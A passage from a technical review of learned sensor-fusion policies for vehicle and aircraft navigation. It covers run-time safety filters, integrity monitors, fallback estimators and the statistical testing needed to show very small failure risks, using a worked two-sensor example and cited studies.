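Training has to account for the prior probabilities of faults, or the policy will learn that faults are common. Suppose that half of the training cases in the two-sensor example contain a fault, no input reveals it, and training minimises the mean squared error. The best weight on sensor A is then 0.02. This almost eliminates the effect of faults, but the noise of sensor B alone produces a risk of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than three times the budget. Lin and colleagues added segments with poor satellite data to balance their training set. That is a sensible way to improve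 performance in bad conditions, but failure rates measured on such a set should not be used as estimates of failure rates on the road.

#### Importance sampling

For ordinary noise, the simulator can draw samples from a distribution that makes large errors common, then weight each sample by the ratio of its probability density under the original distribution to its density under the new one. The weighted fraction of large errors estimates their original probability. For example, a zero-mean Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 m exceeds +5 m with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling needs about 350 million draws to estimate this to within 10%, while sampling from a Gaussian centred on 5 m needs about 570.

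The weights are correct only if the designer knows the original distribution far into its tail. If real errors have heavier tails than the Gaussian, the method gives a precise but incorrect estimate of the risk. The method also becomes harder to use over many steps, because the weights multiply and a few runs may dominate the estimate. As training changes the policy, different errors become dangerous, so the sampling distribution has to change too.

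A designer can combine the three approaches by injecting faults, using importance sampling for the noise within each fault hypothesis, and training on a margin between these measurements. The resulting risk, like the protection level, is still calculated from assumed models.

### Filters tuned by reinforcement learning

Published work on learned filter tuning mostly aims at accuracy. *RL-AKF* adjusts the process covariance of a filter that combines satellite and inertial data. Its state is the current set of noise values, its action is a change to six of them, and its reward is the negative of the position error. When an accurate satellite fix shows that the filter's error is above a threshold, the system collects the most recent data, learns a new process covariance, and sends it back to the filter.

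The average position error was 0.65 m during 10-second satellite outages. During 300-second outages, it was 14.9 m with a wheel-based distance sensor and 15.3 m when an assumption about how a car can move replaced the sensor. These averages give little information about the tail of the error distribution. The state contains no measure of signal quality, so the method is closer to a repeated search for good fixed settings than to a policy that responds to each moment. It also learns only where accurate satellite fixes are available, which excludes many of the places where errors are largest.

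Later work changes the learning algorithm or the quantities it adjusts. *A Dynamic Grid-based Q-learning for Noise Covariance Adaptation in EKF* describes a method that learns the value of covariance settings on a grid and changes the grid as it learns, because a badly chosen fixed grid reduces accuracy. Kobbi, Benamirouche and Tadjine (2025), in *Enhancing pose estimation for mobile robots*, compare several deep reinforcement learning algorithms for an adaptive Kalman filter. Both summaries present adaptation as a way to improve estimation, and neither mentions an integrity constraint.

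Straka and colleagues measured consistency as well as accuracy, which makes their results more informative about integrity. They trained a policy to choose how many iterations a filter uses to approximate its predictions when tracking a turning target from bearings alone. The normalised squared error compares actual errors with the filter's stated covariance. It should average 4 for their four-dimensional state, and a higher average means the filter is overconfident. Each training objective also slightly penalised computing time.

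| What training penalised | Error, fixed setting | Error, learned | Normalised squared error, fixed setting | Normalised squared error, learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the correction to the estimate | 6.01 | 5.63 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| Overconfidence only | 6.46 | 6.87 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Any departure from the expected innovation | 6.54 | 6.36 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The results for the fixed setting differ between rows, so comparisons are safest within a row. Learning improved consistency in all three cases, but it made the estimate less accurate when overconfidence was penalized. The most accurate policy was also the most overconfident of the learned ones, with squared errors averaging 3.6 times those implied by the filter's covariance. Even the best consistency value, 7.1, is well above 4, and a protection level calculated from that policy's covariance would be too small. In separate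 tests with another type of filter, the learned policy matched the accuracy of the best fixed setting, though nobody would have known that setting in advance. Straka and colleagues leave performance outside the training conditions to future work.

Lin and colleagues trained a supervised network that replaces the covariance entirely and gives each innovation a weight between 0 and 1. On 20-second test segments, it reduced the root-mean-square position error from 0.50 m for a Kalman filter to 0.27 m. On a 10.6 km trip, the improvement was smaller, from 0.49 m to 0.42 m. Training penalised errors in position, speed and heading, but did not limit the probability of a large error or include a protection level.

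A literature search in October 2026 found no fusion policy trained to a navigation-grade risk budget and no filter tuned by reinforcement learning with an integrity constraint. Unpublished industrial work or papers that use different terms may exist. The closest match, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026), studies learned policies that keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. Those policies take the position estimate as an input and control the drones' movements, not the sensor fusion.

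## Enforcing the bound at run time

Even after a million training steps, a weight of 0.34 on sensor A is hard to distinguish from the permitted 0.27, so a finished policy may violate the limit without anyone noticing. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) points out that a limit on average cost still permits rare catastrophic failures on individual runs.

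Different safety measures may also rank policies differently. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a mobile robot with seven methods. For a set of states, they calculated every action each network could output if its observations were slightly wrong. The method with the lowest average cost, 1.17, kept all these actions within the safety margins in 97.4% of states. Their own method had a higher cost, 1.52, but reached 99.1%. One method without a safety constraint reached 98.4% but collided in 15% of runs, compared with 4% for the lowest-cost method.

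Designers add a run-time filter, a component outside the learned policy that checks each of the policy's outputs and replaces any that would break the constraint. The filter can be simple enough to verify separately, so its guarantee need not depend on what the policy has learned.

### The run-time loop

At each update, the system goes through these steps:

1. The policy reads its observations and proposes settings, such as a measurement covariance or a set of weights.
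2. The run-time filter checks whether the proposal is in the allowed set. If it is not, the filter projects it onto the set, which means that it substitutes the nearest allowed settings.
3. The fusion system updates its estimate with the allowed settings.
4. A separate calculation produces the protection level from the bounding covariances and the list of faults. The only thing it takes from the policy's side is the settings actually used.
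5. The system compares the protection level with the alert limit and tests whether the sensors agree.
6. If everything passes, the system continues. Otherwise it degrades to a less demanding operation, falls back to a simpler estimator, or alerts the user.

The whole loop has to finish early enough for a warning to arrive within the time to alert.

Saad Saoud and colleagues give a rule for the last step in their proposed tunnel system, which would combine satellite fixes at the tunnel mouths, roadside cameras, and an optical fibre that senses vibrations from passing vehicles.

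| State | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Nominal | The protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass |
| Degraded | The protection level exceeds the alert limit, or the sensors no longer observe the vehicle well enough |
| Fallback | The vehicle's identity, the timing or the bound itself is invalid |

A vehicle can meet the conditions for both degraded and fallback at once, so an implementation should test for fallback first. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the vehicle must switch to an operation with a larger alert limit or stop. Each output carries a time stamp and an expiry time so the vehicle can reject a position that arrives too late.

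The paper does not specify how to calculate the protection level, so its warning about untested bounds applies to this rule too. Saad Saoud and colleagues also ask for evidence of how quickly the system warns, and they consider testing especially important for camera and fibre errors, which may be correlated and non-Gaussian. Until that evidence exists, a "nominal" status means only that the calculated protection level is below its limit.

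### Projecting onto covariance and weight limits

The simplest way to enforce a bound at run time is to clip the value to a range. *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics* (2025), which uses machine learning to set the noise covariances of a vehicle's filter, notes that badly chosen covariances can make the filter diverge. The range for a covariance therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit.

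For a sensor that measures several quantities, the run-time filter should clip the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes. Clipping only the individual variances can miss a direction in which the variance is too small. Suppose a policy outputs two variances of 1 m² with a covariance of 0.99 m². Both variances are above a floor of 0.25 m², but the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01 m², so the standard deviation in one diagonal direction is only 0.1 m. Clipping the eigenvalues would raise the smaller one to 0.25 m².

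A floor based on ordinary noise may also be far too low. In the two-sensor example, sensor A's weight stays at or below 0.25 only if A's variance is at least three times B's. If B's standard deviation is 1.0 m, the floor for A's standard deviation is 1.73 m, even though A's noise is 0.5 m. The possible fault determines this floor, so a direct limit on the weight is easier to check.

With several sensors, the run-time filter can find the nearest permitted weights by solving a small optimisation problem:

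minimise Σₛ (wₛ − ŵₛ)² subject to 0 ≤ wₛ ≤ cₛ and Σₛ wₛ = 1.

Here ŵₛ is the proposed weight for sensor s and cₛ is its cap. If the policy proposes 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and every cap is 0.50, the solution is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The filter splits the first sensor's excess equally between the other two, even if one is much noisier. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) addresses a similar problem in control with a distance measure that depends on the effect on performance. For fusion, the filter could minimise the variance of the fused estimate within the caps.

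For discrete choices, such as which sensors to exclude, a shield blocks every option that breaks the constraint and lets the policy choose from the rest. With ten satellites and at most two exclusions, there are 56 options. Hu and colleagues' protection-level calculation took about 4 milliseconds, so checking all 56 would take about 0.22 seconds, which is acceptable for a receiver that updates once a second. If no option passes, the system has to issue an alert.

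### Control barrier functions

Robotics researchers often use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive when the state x is inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The action must satisfy:

ḣ + αh ≥ 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition limits the speed at which the system can approach the edge, in proportion to the remaining distance. If h is a car's distance from a wall and α = 0.5 per second, the car can approach the wall at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m away and up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away.

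Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use such conditions to keep robots from colliding. At every step, their filter solves:

minimise ½|u − û|² + (ρ/2)|s|² subject to a_c · u + s_c ≥ b_c for every constraint c.

The policy proposes the action û, and the robots execute u. Each constraint is the barrier condition for one obstacle, wall or pair of robots, with a_c and b_c calculated from the current state. The slack s_c, which cannot be negative, allows a violation with a penalty set by ρ. Robots that control their acceleration need this slack because a robot already moving towards an obstacle may have no action that satisfies every condition. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that positive slack keeps the problem solvable but weakens the formal guarantee. The system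 should therefore log the slack at every step.

When the next state is partly random, the condition can apply to the average value of h at that state. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require E[h(next)] ≥ κh(now), with κ between 0 and 1. They use limits on how much h varies in one step to bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps.

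The bound depends heavily on what the designer assumes about rare disturbances. Suppose h starts at 1, κ is 1, the standard deviation of h over one step is at most 0.01, and the operation lasts 150 steps. If the designer knows only that h cannot fall more than 2 below its expected value in one step, the older theorem that Kaypak and colleagues build on gives a bound of 14%. Their new theorem, which assumes Gaussian disturbances, gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is about a million times smaller.

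Barrier functions are difficult to apply to an estimator because its actions change the state estimate, not the vehicle's motion. The true error is unknown, so h has to be something like the alert limit minus the protection level. With an alert limit of 5 m and a protection level of 4 m, a rule that lets h shrink by at most 20% per step would limit the next protection level to 4.2 m. The policy may be able to meet that limit by changing weights while good sensors are available. But when the satellite signal disappears at a tunnel entrance, the protection level grows as the remaining sensors drift, whatever the weights are. The estimator has no action equivalent to braking before a wall. The vehicle's controller could still use a barrier function, for example to slow down as the protection level grows.

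Barrier functions are also difficult to design or verify for large systems, as Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. Limiting a few weights or covariances avoids most of that work.

### Switching to a verified estimator

Run-time assurance often uses the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller operates only while a simpler, verified one is ready to take over. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, describes how the architecture spread to flight control and spacecraft. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that executes the policy's action if the predicted state stays inside a safe set, and otherwise switches to the backup controller. Designers can define the safe set in advance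 or have the system simulate the backup controller from each predicted state. The first method is faster, but an exact safe set is hard to define without making it too restrictive.

For an estimator, the backup can be a conventional filter with fixed covariances. It should run continuously and keep its own estimate, because a backup started from the learned filter's estimate after a failure would inherit that filter's error.

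The backup can also limit the learned estimate while both are working. Let x̂_L be the learned estimate, x̂_V the verified one and x the true position. Then:

|x̂_L − x| ≤ |x̂_L − x̂_V| + |x̂_V − x|.

If the verified filter has a protection level p_V, the learned estimate is safe to use whenever |x̂_L − x̂_V| + p_V is no greater than the alert limit. If the sum is too large, the run-time filter moves the learned estimate towards the verified one until the sum is within the limit. The guarantee holds for any policy, and the method adds no risk beyond that already included in p_V.

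In the two-sensor example, a verified estimate with a weight of 0.165 on sensor A has a protection level of 4.52 m for a 10 m fault, so the learned estimate can differ from it by up to 0.48 m. If the policy always proposes the most accurate weight, 0.8, its estimate without a fault is within this limit about half the time, and the run-time filter moves it in the other half. The resulting root-mean-square error is 0.59 m, compared with 0.74 m for the best fixed weight of 0.27, and the integrity risk is still at most 10⁻⁷. The improvement comes from using A at its full proposed weight when the sensors nearly agree and limiting its influence when they do not.

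This construction suits an estimator well because it needs no model of how an action will affect the vehicle, but it does require a backup with a useful protection level. A backup with a weight of 0.27 would leave only about a centimetre for the policy.

### Adding a monitor to the two-sensor example

A monitor can compare the two sensors directly. If it alerts whenever their readings differ by more than 4.35 m (3.9 standard deviations), it gives a false alert with probability 10⁻⁴.

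At a weight of 0.8, the error of the fused estimate and the difference between the sensors are independent. The probability of a large, undetected error is therefore the probability of a large error times the probability of a missed detection. A 10 m fault in sensor A almost always causes a hazardous error, but the monitor misses it with a probability of only 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying this by the fault probability of 10⁻⁴ gives a risk of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

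Smaller faults are more dangerous. The worst is about 6.1 m, which shifts the estimate by 4.9 m. Noise then pushes the error above 5 m with probability 0.39, and the monitor misses the fault with probability 0.059. The product of these probabilities is 0.023, which gives a risk of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 23 times the budget.

The designer can tighten the threshold, lower the weight on A, or do both. At weights other than 0.8, the error and the difference are correlated, so the calculation has to use their joint distribution. The table gives the risk for the worst fault size.

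| Weight on A | Alert threshold | False alerts per reading | Worst fault | Risk | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4.35 m | 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 m | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.447 m |
| 0.8 | 2.89 m | 10⁻² | 5.7 m | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.447 m |
| 0.6 | 3.70 m | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 m | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.500 m |
| 0.5 | 4.35 m | 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 m | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.559 m |

The system can either keep the most accurate weight, with about a hundred times as many false alerts, or keep the original false-alert rate, which raises the standard deviation by a quarter. Either way, the system now meets the budget for faults of any size, which no fixed weight could do without a monitor.

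Even a false-alert probability of 10⁻⁴ per reading would be too high for aviation. Over fifteen independent readings, the probability of at least one false alert would be 1.5 × 10⁻³, while ICAO allows 8 × 10⁻⁶ for all interruptions in 15 seconds.

### A monitor for a learned camera system

The same kind of monitor can check a neural network. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image and estimate the uncertainty of each coordinate. The system then calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners.

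The network can make large errors on unfamiliar images while stating low uncertainty, so Valentin and colleagues adapted a RAIM test. The system projects the known runway corners back into the image from the calculated position. It divides each mismatch by its stated uncertainty, sums the squares, and rejects the position if the total is improbably large.

The study used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images. It simulated a fault previously seen in practice by placing the far end of the runway 184 m from its true location. The test statistics for the faulty cases were clearly separate from those for the normal cases.

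This evidence comes from one large fault, the easiest kind to detect. The test also has little redundancy. Four corners provide eight coordinates to solve for the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves only two independent checks. If all the corner errors are perfectly correlated, a wrong aircraft position can fit them exactly, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that no residual test can then detect the fault.

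### When the monitor and the policy share an input

The landing monitor depends on the uncertainties the network outputs. If these are too large, they can hide a fault, just as an overly large learned covariance can. Doubling all of them reduces the test statistic to a quarter of its value.

Larger uncertainties make the test less sensitive to faults, as Valentin and colleagues' formula implies. They note this, but a few sentences later they suggest erring towards larger uncertainties and say this keeps the test sensitive. They also found the network slightly overconfident and suggest raising its standard deviations by about 20%, which would lower every test statistic by 31%. The monitor therefore needs a separate covariance from the one used for the error bound.

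Sharing inputs between the policy and the monitor also undermines the usual proofs. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile networks, finds that existing guarantees assume the monitor's estimation error is zero or random. An attacker can violate that assumption, and a persistent sensor bias may too. For example, if the policy and the monitor both use signal strength to assess a satellite, a strong reflected signal may cause errors in both.

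Using two monitors helps less than their separate miss rates suggest. *ReAP* (2026) tested a failure predictor and a failure detector on two learned robot policies, with 150 runs per policy. One policy, OpenVLA, failed in 75 runs. The predictor missed 17 of these failures and the detector missed 30. If the misses were independent, about 7 failures would have escaped both monitors, but 13 did. An alert from either monitor caught 62 failures, with 21 false alarms in the 75 successful runs. Requiring both to alert reduced the false alarms to 6 but caught only 41 failures.

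A shared input shows up in the logs as a test statistic that falls whenever the policy raises a covariance, or as monitors that miss the same events. Ordinary logs contain few known faults, so engineers should add artificial faults to recorded data and replay the result through the whole loop.

### Rapid switching

If the protection level stays close to the alert limit, small fluctuations can switch the service on and off. Suppose the limit is 5 m and the protection level varies independently each second, with a mean of 4.95 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. It then crosses the limit about 26 times a minute. Each upward crossing interrupts the service, and repeatedly switching estimators can make the reported position jump.

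Control systems have a related problem. Oh and colleagues describe earlier findings that a policy that does not account for its run-time filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions, so the system oscillates between the policy's proposals and the filter's corrections.

The usual remedy is to withdraw the system from service immediately but delay its return. For example, the system could withdraw when the protection level exceeds 5 m and return only after the level has stayed below 4.7 m for ten seconds. This reduces availability but does not delay an alert.

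The tunnel system requires several consistent readings before it relies on satellites again, which has the same effect. In the two-sensor example, a 5 m fault in A passes one check with a 4.35 m threshold with probability 0.28. If the noise were independent between readings, the fault would pass ten checks in a row with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the noise barely changed, ten checks would be little better than one at detecting the fault. Saad Saoud and colleagues therefore say that engineers must calibrate the number of readings and the threshold against the chance of accepting a false fix, the delay and the alert limit.

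Rapid switching is easy to find if the log records every change of state with its cause. Its typical signs are many short periods in one state and protection levels clustered around the limit.

### A fallback that is itself unavailable

After an alert in the two-sensor example, the system should withdraw rather than continue with sensor B, even though B has no faults. When there is no fault, large disagreements between the sensors come mostly from B, because B is noisier. After a false alert at the 4.35 m threshold, B's error exceeds 5 m with probability 0.0054. False alerts occur with probability 10⁻⁴, so an automatic switch to B adds a risk of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than five times the whole budget.

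The conditions that stop the main estimator can also affect the backup, so real fallbacks may fail for a similar reason. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026), which proposes a way to detect estimator failures, describes systems that run several estimators as backups for one another, including for satellite outages. It notes that comparing their outputs requires several reliable estimators and becomes harder as more are added.

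The tunnel system depends on a trusted satellite fix at the entrance. If that fix fails its integrity checks, Saad Saoud and colleagues say the infrastructure may still track the vehicle's relative movement, but it cannot use that fix to place the vehicle on the map. A fallback that measures distance from the entrance is therefore of little use if the vehicle doesn't know the entrance's map position.

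A fallback may have high overall availability even if it is usually unavailable when the main estimator fails. To reveal this problem, the system must log the fallback's protection level even when the fallback is not in use. Engineers can then count how often that level exceeded the alert limit when the main estimator failed.

### A policy that relies on the filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a run-time filter does not have to reduce performance. If a perfect filter blocks only actions that could lead to failure, a policy trained with it can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place after training.

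Approximate filters were tested on two simulated driving tasks with five random seeds each. One filter, which simulated each proposed action followed by a safe stop, had no violations. Another, which used a learned estimate of whether the state was safe, had some violations, but fewer than either method without a filter. The policies trained with the filters performed at least as well as the alternatives.

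The proof requires actions with zero probability of failure, which Gaussian sensor noise rules out, so the result doesn't apply to the true position error. It could apply to a constraint on the calculated protection level.

A policy trained with a filter may also never learn to avoid the unsafe actions that the filter corrects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls the mechanism action aliasing, in which many unsafe proposals project to the same safe action and therefore earn the same reward. In the two-sensor example with a cap of 0.25, proposals of 0.3 and 0.8 have identical results, so training does not favor 0.3 over 0.8.

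Gadipudi and colleagues found that a standard learning method trained with their filter collided in 98% of episodes once they removed the filter. Their own method learns only from executed actions and imitates the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states. It had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter when each robot sensed only its surroundings, which is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.17% at 95% confidence. In the same settings, an earlier method that adds a safety term to the reward collided in up to 44% of episodes.

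In a broader study, Hamilton and colleagues also concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it. They trained 880 policies with different filters and training arrangements, using ten random seeds, and tested with and without the filter. They evaluated each final policy 100 times.

Performance can depend on the filter as well. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained policies to control three simulated systems with as few actions as possible. Disabling the filter and its associated penalty shortened the average interval between actions from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. Because the experiment disabled both at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the filter alone.

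Leaving the filter out of training is only a partial solution. In experiments in *FAITH* (2026), which learns its run-time filter, a policy that was not trained through the filter earned less reward when the filter corrected it. Safety was also slightly worse, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions.

Gadipudi and colleagues had a reason to remove their filter, because the joint optimisation for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each step. Clipping a few weights or covariances takes far less time, so a fusion system can keep its filter permanently. The policy's dependence on the filter still matters, because it can make the learned policy useless. If the policy always proposes a weight of 0.8 and the filter always returns 0.25, the system is a fixed-weight estimator and doesn't need the neural network.

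The log should record each proposal next to the settings actually used. If the filter corrects a large share of proposals, or the gap between proposed and applied settings grows, the policy is relying on the filter, even if the protection level still looks normal. Engineers can also replay recorded data with the filter off and count how many proposals would have broken the limit.

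## Showing that the constraint holds before use

A run-time filter compares a calculated protection level with the alert limit, so it protects the user only if the calculation is right. Before the system enters service, its designers have to show that the error exceeds the protection level no more often than the risk budget allows. Test data alone can show this for moderate risks, but for a risk of 10⁻⁷ the designers have to rely on assumptions about noise and faults, and use data mainly to check them.

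### How much testing a small probability needs

If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that a budget of 10⁻⁷ is met therefore takes 30 million independent trials without a failure. One failure raises the number to 47 million, and two raise it to 63 million.

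Even a good system may not pass a test that requires 30 million trials without a failure. A system whose risk is exactly 10⁻⁷ per trial has only a 5% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of that risk still fails the test about one time in four.

Errors in position estimates change slowly, so consecutive estimates are not independent trials. If errors become independent only every 100 seconds, 30 million trials take 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years of operation. That interval is realistic, since Hu and colleagues measured correlation times of 55 seconds for the horizontal error and 139 seconds for the vertical error on their main drive, and 28 and 52 seconds in the second test. This correlation reduced more than a thousand protection levels per drive to between 9 and 44 effective samples. With no violations in so few samples, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is between 7% and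 32%.

Testing many vehicles at once saves time only if their errors are independent, but receivers in the same city share satellites and atmospheric delays. Even if the errors were independent, demonstrating the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Reid and colleagues derived for cars would take 300 million hours without a failure. Ten thousand cars driving two hours a day would need 41 years to accumulate those hours. Retraining the policy may restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

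The test also needs a reference position much more accurate than the system's. When the horizontal margin of Hu and colleagues' protection level was smallest, at 0.44 m, the reference had an uncertainty of 0.05 to 0.40 m. For a car with a 0.57 m alert limit, a reference that uncertain could hide a real failure or produce a false one.

### Bounds from a calibration set

Conformal prediction turns held-out data into a bound without assuming that errors are Gaussian. In the split version, the designer trains the system on one part of the data and keeps another part as a calibration set. For each of the n calibration cases, the designer calculates a score, such as the absolute error divided by the system's stated standard deviation σ. For a permitted failure probability α, the bound uses:

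q̂ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The protection level for a new case is q̂σ, and the error exceeds it with probability at most α.

The proof requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.1%, the bound is the largest calibration score, and a new score has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it. With any smaller α, the formula gives a rank of 1,000, but there are only 999 scores, so the only valid bound is infinite.

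The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. In the two-sensor example with a weight of 0.8 on sensor A and no monitor, suppose a designer uses 9,999 calibration cases and an α of 10⁻⁴. About 37% of such calibration sets contain no fault in sensor A, and their bound is typically about 1.8 m. The other 63% contain at least one fault, and their bound is around 8 m. New errors exceed the bound at a rate of about 2α in the first group and less than α in the second, so the average over both groups is exactly α. However, the designer has only one calibration set and may not know which kind it is.

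Conformal risk control extends the idea from coverage to other losses. *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees* (2025) applies it to indoor navigation, where a wrong instruction may send a user to the wrong place and a missing one may make them miss a turn. The designer has a setting λ that makes the system more cautious, and chooses the smallest value that satisfies:

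(n / (n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ β.

R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set, B is the largest possible loss, and β is the permitted expected loss. Besides exchangeability, the method requires that the loss never rises as λ increases, that it never drops suddenly just after a value of λ, and that the most cautious setting keeps every loss at or below β. In a fusion system, λ could multiply the protection level, and the loss could be 1 for a large, unannounced error and 0 otherwise. Raising λ only makes the system withdraw more often, so the loss cannot rise.

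For a loss between 0 and 1, B is 1, so the term 1/(n + 1) must be at most β even if the calibration set contains no failures. A β of 10⁻⁷ therefore requires about 10 million calibration cases, or about 20 million if one of them is a failure.

The table compares this minimum with the number of failure-free trials that the 3/n rule requires. Having 95% confidence in the particular system at hand takes three times as many trials as a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets.

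| Permitted failure probability | Calibration cases, average guarantee | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Duration of those trials at one per 100 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 48 minutes |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 2,995 | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | about 30,000 | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9,999,999 | about 30 million | 95 years |

These methods are therefore practical for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻³, and perhaps 10⁻⁴ with a large test campaign. The bound is also loose at these minimum sizes because it depends on the single worst case.

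Exchangeability fails if the designer shuffles individual seconds of a few drives into the training and calibration sets, because neighbouring seconds have almost the same error. It is safer to treat each drive as one case, but n is then the number of drives. The guarantee also averages over conditions. To obtain it separately for tunnels, tall streets and open roads, the designer needs enough calibration cases in each. (Weighted and adaptive conformal methods, which the discussion of changing conditions covers, relax the exchangeability assumption.)

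These methods can be used under a smaller budget by calibrating on simulated faults. In the two-sensor example, a fault has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so if faults may use half of the 10⁻⁷ budget, the system may fail in one in 2,000 faulted cases. A calibration set of 1,999 simulated faults is enough for an average guarantee at that level. But the simulated faults must be exchangeable with real ones, which is a strong claim, and the fault-free half of the budget needs a separate argument.

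### Testing several settings, and correcting an existing policy

Conformal risk control needs a setting that always makes the system safer when moved in one direction. Many fusion settings do not work this way. For example, raising a measurement covariance reduces the effect of a faulty sensor, but raising it too far leaves too much noise from the other sensors.

*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, removes this condition. The designer lists candidate settings and tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit. The calibration data give a p-value, the largest probability of results at least this good if the hypothesis is true. After correcting for testing several candidates, the designer may use any setting whose hypothesis the test rejects. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these settings meet the limit.

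If a candidate has no failures in n independent cases, its p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the risk limit. Testing one candidate at α = 10⁻⁷ and δ = 5% again requires 30 million cases. With 100 candidates, the simplest correction divides δ by 100, which raises the number to 76 million. Alternatively, the designer can fix the order of testing in advance, start with the candidate expected to be safest, and stop at the first one that fails the test. Each test then uses the full δ, so a designer who can judge well which candidates are safe needs few extra cases to test many of them.

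An operator may already have a policy and want to change it as little as possible. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start from such a policy and add a rule for switching to a fallback. They prove that the best rule switches only where doing so reduces the probability of a violation most. In practice a model estimates this reduction and gives each case a score. The system keeps the original action if the score is below a threshold τ, and uses the fallback otherwise. The algorithm chooses the largest τ for which:

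(number of violations in the calibration set at τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the risk budget. If the fallback can never cause a violation, the expected risk stays within ε for any exchangeable data. A poor score then causes unnecessary switches but no extra risk.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, where the policy chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. They counted an action as a violation if its loss was 7 or more on a ten-point scale, a threshold that additional testing never reached. With a 2% limit on violations, the algorithm reduced them from 4% to 2% by switching 6% of cases to additional testing. The mean loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while testing everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

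With a stricter definition of a violation, no action was entirely safe, but the algorithm reduced violations from 18% to its 10% budget by switching 9% of cases. Switching at random needed 22% for the same result. In another experiment, the method controlled when questions went from a small language model to a larger one. It met error budgets of 25% to 35% with 12% to 19% less computation than random switching.

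A fusion system can withdraw with an alert, which never causes an integrity failure. It could therefore use the stronger guarantee, with the learned policy as the original and withdrawal as the fallback. But if the risk budget ε is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases, no threshold passes and the algorithm always uses the fallback. With the 5,000 calibration cases of the language-model experiment and a budget of 10⁻⁷, the system would never be in service.

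The guarantee weakens if the fallback is another estimator, because that estimator can fail. Under further conditions, the risk may exceed ε by a constant times log(n + 1)/(n + 1). The constant depends on the data, but even if it were 1, reducing this excess to 10⁻⁷ would take about 190 million cases.

### How navigation reaches small probabilities

Navigation engineers obtain figures like 10⁻⁷ by multiplying and extrapolating, using the protection-level equation given earlier with an assumed prior probability for each fault and a simple distribution for the remaining errors. For each sensor or satellite i, they choose a Gaussian overbound with standard deviation σᵢ and a limit bᵢ on its bias. With fusion weights wᵢ, the position error has a bounding variance of Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² and a largest possible bias of Σ |wᵢ| bᵢ.

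Hu and colleagues solve the equation by repeatedly halving an interval that starts at 0 to 500 m, keeping the half that contains the answer. Sixteen halvings narrow it to less than a centimetre. *AMISS* (2026), an integrity framework for navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, uses the same search.

*AMISS* also treats the horizontal error as a distance in two dimensions. If both components are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, this distance exceeds 5.68 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁷. The corresponding multiplier for a single axis is 5.33, so using it here would understate the risk.

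#### What makes an overbound valid

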